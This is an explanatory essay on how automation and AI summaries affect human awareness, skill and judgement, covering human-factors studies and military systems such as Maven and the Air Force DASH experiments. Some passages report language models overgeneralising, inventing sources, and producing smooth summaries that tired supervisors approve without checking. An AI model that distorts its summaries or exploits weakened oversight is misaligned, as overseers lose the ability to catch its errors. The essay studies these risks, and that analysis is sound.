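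The first stage, gathering information, seems the safest to hand over. In *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a study from Texas Tech University, 72 people controlled simulated air traffic with a collision-detection system that automated one of the four stages. When the system was unreliable, people took longer to notice an approaching collision if it automated a later stage than if it only gathered information. The delay was associated with poorer awareness of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations.

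In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and also found that the more of the work a machine did, the better people performed while it was working properly. But they also knew less about the situation and coped worse when the machine failed. These problems seemed most likely to appear once the machine went beyond analysing information and started choosing actions.

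That is fairly good news for a leader who wants an assessment rather than an order. But analysis aids in experiments of this kind tend to highlight or combine data and leave the conclusion to the person. When a language model writes "the residents expect an attack", its output is already a conclusion, and it may leave only one sensible thing to do next.

### Out of the loop

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise her as saying that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators' skills and awareness decline, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. If a system fails once in every thousand shifts, an operator who works 200 shifts a year will have to take over about once in five years, probably in circumstances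 the designers didn't foresee.

Researchers call the poorer performance of people who let a machine interpret for them the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley divides it into difficulty noticing that something has failed and difficulty working out what state the system is in. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes two accidents that illustrate these difficulties. On a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, an engine gradually lost power while the autopilot compensated. The crew didn't know until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. In Detroit in 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off without setting the flaps. They relied on an automatic warning for that mistake, but it didn't sound, and the plane crashed, leaving one survivor on board.

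Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 by having people make navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The researchers varied how much control people kept. At one extreme, people decided everything themselves. At the levels in between, the system recommended a choice, acted once they agreed, or acted unless they vetoed it. At the other extreme, the system decided everything. Then the system failed, and people had to decide alone.

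People who had worked with the automation took longer to decide after it failed, and this delay was associated with poorer situation awareness. They still knew the basic facts of the journey but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for it, which Endsley calls comprehension, the second level of situation awareness. The loss was smaller when people kept some control. Endsley and Kiris considered lapses of vigilance and changes in feedback as possible causes, but thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

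This result suggests that sending the evidence along with the conclusion is not enough. The information inequality limits what a reader could learn from a summary, but the people in this experiment had the facts. They didn't work out what the facts meant, probably because the system was doing it for them.

A later experiment gave nearly the opposite result. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students play a game in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for those that got through, and there were always too many to eliminate. The researchers created ten levels of automation by dividing four tasks differently between student and computer: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. In some rounds they froze the game to ask questions, as in SAGAT. In others they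 returned full control to the student three times, at random intervals, for a minute each time.

Again only comprehension differed between the levels, but this time the students understood the game better when the computer selected the option or helped to select it, even at the fully automatic level, where they only watched. Kaber and Endsley's explanation is that students who had to select for themselves had too little time left to take in what was on the screen. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which appears to be a fuller account of the same experiment, reports that automating the selection also lowered workload.

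When control came back to them, students were slowest to recover at the two levels that let them queue up boxes in advance, apparently because they were thinking about future boxes instead of the failure in front of them. One of those levels was also among the best for comprehension, so good comprehension didn't guarantee a quick recovery.

The experiments are compatible if delegation both removes a reason to think about the evidence and frees some time to look at it. In a game with more boxes than anybody can handle, time is scarce, so handing over a choice helps. On the navigation task, people may have already had enough time and lost only the reason to think. This is a guess, and 30 students are not many for comparing ten levels. But it is a reason to ask whether the patrol leader is overloaded before deciding how much to automate.

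### Reading a summary instead of the sources

The expert systems of the 1990s each covered one narrow task, but a language model will interpret almost anything for anyone who asks. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 people, on how this affects the reader. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment and several of the others. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Half learned about it from ChatGPT and half from a Google search, taking as long as they liked, and then they wrote the advice.

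The ChatGPT users spent less time learning, felt they had learned less and put less thought into the advice they wrote. It was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like everyone else's in their group. Melumad adds in ScienceAlert that independent readers, who didn't know which tool the writer had used, found this advice less helpful and were less likely to adopt it.

Melumad and Yun tested whether the difference arose only because ChatGPT showed people less varied material. They gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a list of linked websites or as a single summary, and the difference remained. It also remained when everyone used Google and only some saw its AI-written overview instead of the ordinary links.

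Adding links to the summary didn't help either. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* describes an experiment with about 800 people and a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four clicked on any of the links. A leader given a link to the patrol's notes might well not open it.

"Shallower knowledge" slightly overstates what these experiments measured. Melumad and Yun judged depth from participants' own reports and the advice they wrote. New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025) says that users of summaries also "retained less", but the paper's abstract mentions no test of memory. Some participants may have known more than they bothered to write, since, as Hedrih points out, their payment didn't depend on the quality of the advice. Users of summaries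 also spent less time learning, which may explain part of the difference.

Other evidence is more favourable to summaries. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which people who learned from a video with a generated summary or mind map did better on an immediate test than those who had the video alone. The summary supplemented the source in that experiment, whereas it replaced the source in most of Melumad and Yun's. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found that people who used language models explored more of the web. Curious people may be more likely to do both, but the finding suggests that not everyone stops at the summary.

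### Learning a skill and keeping it

Thin advice about tomatoes shows what a person learned from one session. Skill is what they can do next time without help, and people can fail to acquire a skill or lose one they had.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the first possibility with 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a programming library. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. In a pilot, 35% of those who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. For the main study, the researchers used a different recruitment platform and watched recordings of participants' screens.

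The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower, out of 27, than the group without it. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 divided by 27 is nearer 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished the second task and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

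How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
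| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These 24 people averaged about 51%, so the group without AI must have averaged roughly two-thirds. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. They let the assistant explain things but applied the explanations themselves.

The table is suggestive at best. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to AI, but people chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more motivated or more capable. The highest score comes from only two people. The overall difference between the groups is better evidence, though it concerns one software library and a quiz taken straight afterwards. *The calculator analogy*, an article on language models in education, cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that associate using these models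 with moderate to large gains in achievement. One of them found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy. AI can evidently help people learn, so the developers' lower scores may be due more to trying to finish a job quickly than to AI assistance in general.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for the second possibility, deskilling, among doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can point to suspicious areas on the video as they work. The four Polish centres in the study kept the tool after introducing it, although news reports said that the doctors did worse after losing it. The centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, as Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* explains. The researchers compared the unassisted colonoscopies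 with those from the three months before AI was introduced.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

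All of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may have grown used to the AI pointing out adenomas and stopped searching so hard. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune's Sasha Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and that overreliance was probably part of the cause. If so, the doctors had lost awareness at the time and could recover it quickly by paying more attention. If they had lost skill, recovery would take longer. The detection rate would look the same in both cases, but measuring it again some weeks after the doctors stopped using AI altogether might distinguish them.

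Beginners may fare differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI from the start did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, but the tool could plausibly teach trainees what to look for by pointing out what they missed.

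### When the account itself is wrong

The losses described so far come from how people respond to an account, even an accurate one, but the account may also be faulty. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models with the originals to check for overgeneralisation, such as changing "the treatment helped the patients in this trial" to "the treatment helps patients". Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when asked to be accurate. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation when compared with summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

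This kind of error is hard to catch from the summary alone. "Families are leaving the town" is as clear and consistent as "one shopkeeper says several families left overnight", and nothing in the first sentence would prompt the leader to ask how many people said so. The error also removes uncertainty that nobody decided to remove.

Later tests have mixed results and mostly measure other things. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* (2026), raters scored how well models' answers matched those in published medical reviews, giving an average of 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 5. The reviews' answers were more relevant and nuanced, while the models gave more general background. *Human researchers are superior to large language models* (2025) reports that the best model found 13 of the 18 relevant articles for a review and also listed one that didn't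 exist.

By contrast, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) found models about as good as experts at summarising an agreed set of recommendations on knee rehabilitation. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) compared experts and models on identifying what affected the strength of findings in cancer papers. Individual experts tended to mention different factors, and the models often combined points from several experts, although Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano sometimes distorted or invented content. Models seem to do well at condensing a clear document and less well at finding the material and judging its relevance. These findings do not show whether overgeneralisation has become less common.

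### Accepting the machine's answer

*Automation*, a NASA report on decision aids, recounts that airlines and other industries introduced automated aids partly to reduce human error. The aids also created a new source of error, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Someone may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

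In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. People's reliance also depended on how hard the task was and how competent or well tested the adviser was said to be. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, so the results may not apply to trained crews. But they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it more than they should.

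Accepting a machine's answer over your own isn't always a mistake. Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question about each report correctly 95% of the time, a leader does so 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 2,000 reports, the program is wrong about 100 times, and the leader disagrees with it in about 85 of those cases. The leader also disagrees in about 285 of the 1,900 cases where the program is right. The program is therefore right in 77% of their disagreements, so a leader who always overrode it would be right less often than one who always accepted its answer.

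Checking the evidence in the 370 disagreements could still catch 85 of the 100 errors, but this depends on the leader forming an independent view. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people also rely more on an AI's suggestions when they have had little time to look at the situation first. A leader who reads the program's answer before the notes may agree with most of the 100 errors and believe they have checked them.

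### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Many organisations respond to the risk of error by requiring a person to supervise the machine. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is self-defeating with AI agents, because "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent is a language model that carries out many steps on its own, such as editing files or making payments, and asks for approval along the way. Its supervisor has to approve one request after another while following a plan that unfolds faster than anyone can read. People tire of this, stop looking closely and come to rely on shortcuts. Even experienced developers may take an agent's plan as a true description of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work, which makes them worse at spotting mistakes.

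Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the machine. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. They present this as a possibility and don't measure it.

If the leader's own accuracy fell from 85% to 75%, the leader would disagree with 75 of the program's 100 errors and with 475 of its correct answers. The leader would have about 50% more cases to check and would catch ten fewer errors. Someone short of time will probably respond by checking less.

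The evidence that supervising causes the decline is weak. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who *use* AI to write or learn, along with developers' own accounts of being bored and distracted. Shen and Tamkin's developers weren't supervising work they already knew how to do. The colonoscopy study is closer, since those doctors were experts working alongside a machine, but it has the limits described above. The out-of-the-loop experiments do show that monitoring can weaken comprehension within a single session. It is reasonable to worry that months of supervising AI agents would reduce an expert's skill, but nobody has properly tested this.

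Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that fuller explanations will solve the problem, because people seldom read them closely and an explanation can steer the reader towards the machine's answer. Both replies are sensible, although the first is about how hard it is to authorise actions this way now, and people could still get better at it.

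A different objection is that delegation frees attention for harder questions. Nobody thinks commanders should have to count the people in the square themselves. If a program reads the routine reports, the leader can spend the morning talking to shopkeepers, which no program in the vehicle can do. The box game partly supports this objection, because the students understood more when the computer made some of the choices. Developers who used their help only to ask about concepts also learned about as much as those who had no help.

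But the freed attention often doesn't go anywhere useful. Melumad and Yun's participants saved time by reading a summary, and then spent less time on the advice as well. An organisation may also fill the freed time by giving the leader three times as many reports to approve. And the harder questions often depend on the easy ones. The interpreter noticed the shut bakery because she walks past it every morning, and if a camera had been watching the street for her, she might have stayed at home.

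## How commanders form a picture of a battle, and where AI enters

A brigade commander leads several thousand soldiers from a headquarters that may be miles from the fighting, and learns about the fighting mainly from other people's accounts. Before an observation reaches the commander, several people have decided whether to pass it on and what it means, and software now makes some of those decisions.

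### From the drone to the commander

Suppose a drone photographs three trucks under the trees of an orchard north of the market town. Somebody chose to film the orchard instead of the road to the south. An analyst infers from the picture that the shapes under the branches are trucks, and from their outline that they are military. The analyst doesn't mention the tractor in the next field.

At headquarters, the intelligence staff consider the trucks alongside what they already know, including the patrol's report of an empty market. They infer that the trucks brought the force the residents fear, and drop other explanations, such as an ally having parked them there. The operations staff then work out what the brigade could do. If that includes an attack, soldiers follow the steps described in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). They find possible targets, identify and locate them,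 rule out any they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire. Analysts then examine the damage, which produces new pictures to interpret.

Finally, a staff officer briefs the commander, perhaps with one sentence about the trucks and two or three alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. The officer leaves out the plans the staff rejected and often the reasons for rejecting them. The commander has to judge what the enemy intends, choose a plan and say what to find out next, which determines where the drone goes.

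Choices made early in this chain, such as which roads to photograph, are the hardest to undo. A commander who doubts that the trucks belong to the enemy can ask to see the photograph, but if nobody photographed the southern road, there is no image to review when the commander starts to worry about it.

### The commander's glance

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote *On War* in the early 19th century, called what good commanders add to all this *coup d'œil*, French for "glance". Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, quote his description of it as "the rapid discovery of a truth" that ordinary minds miss or reach only after long reflection. He meant the mind's eye more than the physical one. A commander who has it might realise at once that the trucks are there to draw the brigade away from the bridge.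 Clausewitz thought this ability was partly inborn, but that commanders developed it through education, experience and practice.

The interpreter did much the same with the bakery, but she drew on a childhood in the town rather than on other battles. Clausewitz's definition, though, covers only the glances that turn out to be right. The French generals of 1940 also had long experience and felt sure of what they saw, and a commander probably can't at the time tell a correct intuition from a confident mistake.

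John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the many people who take it as advice to go round the loop faster than the enemy overlook the most important step, orientation. In this step, people interpret what they observe using their culture, previous experience and new information. Boyd thought that orientation also shapes what people observe next, much like the frames that Gary Klein describes. For example, officers who expect an attack from the north will keep sending the drone north, and if they are wrong, going round the loop faster will only give them more pictures of the wrong road.

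Critics say the loop is too vague to test. Johnson more or less accepts this but defends the loop as a helpful analogy, which seems the right way to use it.

Armies that practise mission command need many people, not only the commander, to be well oriented. Suppose a patrol is ordered to hold a bridge so that ambulances can cross it by two o'clock. At one o'clock the patrol leader finds that the bridge can't bear an ambulance's weight, but there is another one upstream. A leader who knows the purpose of the order can move there instead of holding a useless bridge, but first has to work out whether the patrol can arrive in time, where the enemy is, and whether anyone else is relying on the first bridge.

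Johnson adds that trust and a shared outlook let senior officers supervise less, so units can react faster. Better screens could help by showing every patrol what the others have found, but could also tempt a general to give orders about individual vehicles, which is why officers sometimes talk of "tactical generals".

### What Maven does

The best-known AI system in this chain is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir supplies to the U.S. military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes its functions, partly from unpublished Palantir documents. At U.S. Central Command in 2024, the system drew on 179 sources of data, including drones, satellites and radar. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target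 and compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike it by distance, fuel and time. A recommendation program ranks these options.

Maven takes over much of the analyst's first look and some of the operations staff's work. Language models extend this automation to interpretation. A former chief technology officer of the programme said the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and suggest courses of action. These tasks belong to what Endsley calls comprehension and projection, and are close to what Boyd meant by orientation. People still choose the target and order the strike.

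In the orchard, the system might mark the trucks and show that similar ones had been there on the previous two nights. It would probably be less help with the bakery, because an image-recognition model labels the kinds of object its developers trained it to find, and a closed shop that ought to be open isn't one of them. An analyst checking the labels will notice a tractor marked "truck", but finding a truck the system missed requires someone to watch the unmarked footage too.

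Maven's supporters can answer that nobody was watching much of that footage before. According to CSIS, drones in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could view, and some of it was never seen. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the programme, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that would leave 18 minutes for analysis, and software that halved the collecting time would increase this to more than five hours.

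Cukor's percentages come from an interview and look more like an impression than a measurement. Still, there is good evidence that human staffs filter heavily and overlook a great deal. Whether staffs with AI overlook less is a separate question, and answering it would require counting what both kinds of staff missed. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it gives no such count.

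### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which helped develop the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

The comparison is between two cells in different decades, one fighting a war and the other running exercises against practice targets. The corps didn't replace 2,000 of its own people with 20. At least 21 companies supplied software for the exercises, and their engineers presumably aren't among the 20. The claim is also about the cell's efficiency, and isn't evidence that it chose the right targets more often. The comparison does suggest that a small group can now do work that once needed a very large one.

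Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is plenty of time to confirm that a box contains a truck, but very little to work out why the truck is there.

Soldiers in the exercises had some idea of what an algorithm should find, so they noticed that it performed worse when the weather changed, and the developers improved it. One of the corps's generals gave Maven a "C" in 2024, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, and warned that AI could lead its users to the wrong conclusion. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since then.

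Maven has spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In April 2025, NATO committed to using it (Breaking Defense, *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, 2025). NATO (2026) announced that its version had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June, meaning that it met the requirements of NATO's operational command. NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network.

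A NATO admiral told Janes, a defence publisher, that the alliance was introducing Maven to improve "situational understanding" and decisions in its headquarters. To test whether it does, someone would have to ask officers with and without the system what was happening in an exercise, and what would follow if one of the facts changed. The technical milestone and the security clearance don't test this.

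### Plans in seconds

The U.S. Air Force has published more figures, from a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build tools over about two weeks, and military staff work through simulated battles with and without them. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* covers the first experiment. Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs reported on the second in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and on the third in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

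| Experiment (2025) | Task | Speed | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Deciding what could be done about a unit or event | Seven times faster with AI | Error rates similar; three times as many valid solutions with AI |
| DASH 2 | Choosing weapons for a target | Under 10 seconds for AI; about 16 minutes for people | Error rates similar; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3 | Generating courses of action | Under a minute for AI; about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97%; people 48% |

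The gains in speed are probably too large to come entirely from how the experiments were run, though the exact numbers depend on what one counts. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general on the project says that people in DASH 2 produced three plans in 16 minutes and AI produced ten in about eight seconds. AI was therefore about 400 times faster per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the director of the experiments says that recommendations came 16 times faster. In DASH 1, the staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

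The validity figures are weaker evidence. The Air Force evaluated the DASH 3 plans itself, and Henley's report doesn't identify the judges, their criteria or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. The 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the human participants overall. The director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, and one participant was an airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the company with the best tool reformatted all the data and rewrote the text so that its software could use them.

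Some of these conditions are realistic, since battles are stressful and unfamiliar, and people forget what they read in a briefing. But in a real battle, a company may not have time to tidy its spreadsheets. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

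*Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes a fairer test, done in the early 2000s, of CADET, a program that worked out detailed plans for an army brigade. The researchers made the program's plans look like those of human staffs and distributed both at random to nine serving officers, most of them colonels or lieutenant colonels. The officers gave the two sets of plans nearly the same grades, though the program's had taken about 20 minutes and the human ones about 16 hours of work. The test covered only five scenarios, all of them brigade attacks, but its result is easier to interpret than the DASH percentages.

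DASH 2 also showed that software can generate plans faster than people can review them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for a single problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be faulty. The tools ranked their solutions, so nobody had to look at them all, but the software was then selecting what to show the commander, which staff officers used to do.

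The faults were also hard to spot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, one proposal was to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Someone who hadn't been told about the clouds could easily approve that plan. The organisers of DASH 3 had people add the effects of weather by hand, so it isn't clear how far its 97% figure applies to mistakes of this kind. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggests giving AI tasks narrow enough that people still have a good intuition of what the result should look like.

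In May 2026 the Air Force connected three tools from different companies. The first identified what was in the battle area, the second chose weapons or other ways to deal with it, and the third wrote courses of action. An officer said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task could now finish five or six. The Air Force was still analysing the data and gave no validity figures. If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73% of the time (0.9³). If the first tool mistook an ally's trucks for the enemy's, the other two could work correctly and still produce a plan to attack the ally.

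Ohlund says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that later experiments will use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems will be closer to what commanders face, but the percentage of valid answers will be harder to determine.

### Cheap predictions and the value of judgement

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, expect all this to make people more important. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of whatever is needed alongside it, much as cheap cars make roads more valuable. Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, summarises their scheme as dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction includes interpreting the data, and judgement means working out which action best serves one's goals and values.

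The patrol's choice of road illustrates the difference. Let *p* be the probability of an ambush on the main road, *A* the harm an ambush would do and *D* the cost of a detour. If the detour is safe, the patrol should take it when

*p* × *A* > *D*.

If an ambush would be 20 times as bad as the delay, the patrol should take the detour whenever the probability of an ambush, *p*, is above 5%. If the patrol is carrying blood for a field hospital, people may also die because of the delay. An ambush might then be only twice as bad as the delay, which would raise the threshold to 50%. A model can estimate *p*, but somebody has to decide how bad a late delivery is compared with an ambush, and has to do so far more often when predictions arrive for every road every ten minutes.

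This use of "judgement" differs from the Army's. In the Army's scheme, getting from an empty square to the understanding that an attack is coming takes judgement. For Goldfarb and Lindsay, that step is mostly prediction, so their argument would still hold if a machine understood the town better than any officer did.

The economic reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it is a forecast that depends on judgement staying hard to automate. The DASH 2 tools already ranked their solutions partly by the commander's intent. If models became good at predicting what a commander would prefer, part of judgement would be automated too, though somebody would still have to answer for the preference. The point about data seems safer. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a version of the argument published in The National Interest, holds that good data and clear judgement are easier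 to get in peacetime commerce than in combat. An enemy can deliberately create false data, for example by parking wooden decoy trucks in an orchard, which a shop's customers rarely try to do to its sales forecast.

Johnson makes the stronger claim that AI can't reliably replace or even complement people in understanding the strategic environment. One reason is that nobody has data on a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, so a model would have to rely on simulations. Opponents also react, and change the rules when it suits them. Johnson thinks people cope better because they can reason from odd facts to the best explanation, while machines extend patterns from old data. Designers also can't write everything that people care about, such as mercy, into a program.

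Johnson's point about explanation, made in 2022 about narrow systems, has held up least well. Since then, models have learned to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and Anthropic's researchers have traced a medical answer through a model's internal representation of the disease that would explain the symptoms. The lack of data is a real problem, but human commanders face it too, since no living general has fought a nuclear war against a nuclear power. Mercy is part of judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. Johnson's "cannot" is therefore a conjecture. The DASH results are some evidence against it for tactical problems, but DASH didn't test anyone's grasp of strategy.

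Johnson's warning that AI used in tactical decisions may have strategic effects is more persuasive. A patrol that fires across a border on a program's recommendation may start a crisis between governments, however junior its leader. Allowing AI only in small tactical decisions, as some people would, does not remove that risk.

### Where commanders would get their experience

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that *coup d'œil* grows through repeated practice, and that officers who habitually accept recommendations will stop getting that practice. This concerns them more than whether a machine's recommendation is better on a given day. Cropsey's safety net also depends on practice, since an officer who has never chosen weapons in bad weather is unlikely to have much intuition about how cloud affects infrared.

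They also worry about "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on similar models and so misses the same things. Agreement among the three lookouts from earlier was strong evidence only because their errors were independent. If all three repeated the answer of one program that was right 80% of the time, they would always agree and still be right only 80% of the time. A commander who took them for independent observers would be far too confident. Researchers would have to measure how similar the errors of military systems are.

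A third worry is that developers build political choices into software where commanders can't see them. One example could be the confidence threshold above which a model marks a building as hostile.

The evidence that AI erodes command judgement is thin. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted 60% to 80% of automated recommendations even when these were wrong. That would be alarming if it held for commanders, but the research measured automation bias at the time of a decision, not the loss of a skill over years. The Polish colonoscopy study is closer to their concern, but it studied doctors and couldn't separate lost skill from lost attention.

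*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an experiment with officers at Fort Leavenworth. One team of eight planned by hand, and another team of eight used CADET and other aids. The researchers found no sign that the aids encouraged formulaic planning, and thought they might help officers explore unusual plans. This is mildly reassuring, but a single experiment offers little evidence about officers who use such aids for a whole career, since these majors and lieutenant colonels had presumably learned to plan without them.

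AI might also give officers more practice. Few of them command in a real battle more than a handful of times, so most of their experience comes from exercises, which take a lot of work to prepare. NATO has already used Maven to automate the script of an exercise and the responses of the opposing force. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a system under development at West Point that would let commanders try out courses of action in a simulation during an operation. An officer who used it to ask what would happen if a bridge were down, rather than only to get the top-ranked plan, would be practising the sort of question by which we recognise understanding.

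Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to have officers write down their reasoning, argue against a machine's recommendation and keep the ability to work without it. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* describes how the U.S. Army is already building Maven into its training at Fort Leavenworth. The Army could test the erosion argument there by giving the same problem, without the software, to officers who learned with it and officers who learned without it, and having senior officers grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. It would have to run the test fairly soon, while there are still enough officers who learned without the software.

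## Military cases in which an assessment was passed on

Until the Army runs such a test, much of the evidence about relying on someone else's interpretation in war comes from individual incidents. The same four questions apply to five well-known incidents from 1983 to 2026: what the sensors detected, who or what interpreted it, what the next person received, and who could have noticed an error. The records differ a lot in quality. The U.S. military held formal inquiries into the attack on the frigate USS Stark and the shooting down of an airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes. The account of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who dismissed a missile warning, comes mainly from his own memory. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, an Israeli targeting program, comes from anonymous officers. The Pentagon hasn't released its findings about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

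### A friendly aircraft

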